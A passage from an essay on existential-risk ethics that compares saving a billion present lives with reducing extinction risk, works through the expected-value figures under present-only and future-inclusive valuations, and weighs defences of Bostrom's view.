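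Counting only present lives does not support this conclusion. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, so the first button is 125,000 times better. To match it, the second button would have to lower the risk by 12.5 percentage points. The second button is better only if future people count and there would be a great many of them. If each one-in-a-million reduction is worth 5 million lives, the second button matches the first by lowering the risk by 2 basis points. With Bostrom's figures for a technologically mature civilisation, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is more than enough.

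Defenders of Bostrom can also say that a billion deaths are no less terrible because something else is worse. Losing an eighth of humanity would probably destabilise the world, so the first button may well lower existential risk by more than the second. Ranking outcomes also doesn't determine what people are morally allowed to do, since someone can think that preventing extinction is more valuable and still believe in a duty to rescue people in immediate danger. Bostrom himself proposed prioritising existential risk as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral aims.

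These replies don't fully solve the problem. In the 5 million row of the table, a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody counts for more than 600 times as much as the 8,000 people. A writer can give separate figures for present and future lives, so that readers who reject the 5 million can still use the 8,000.
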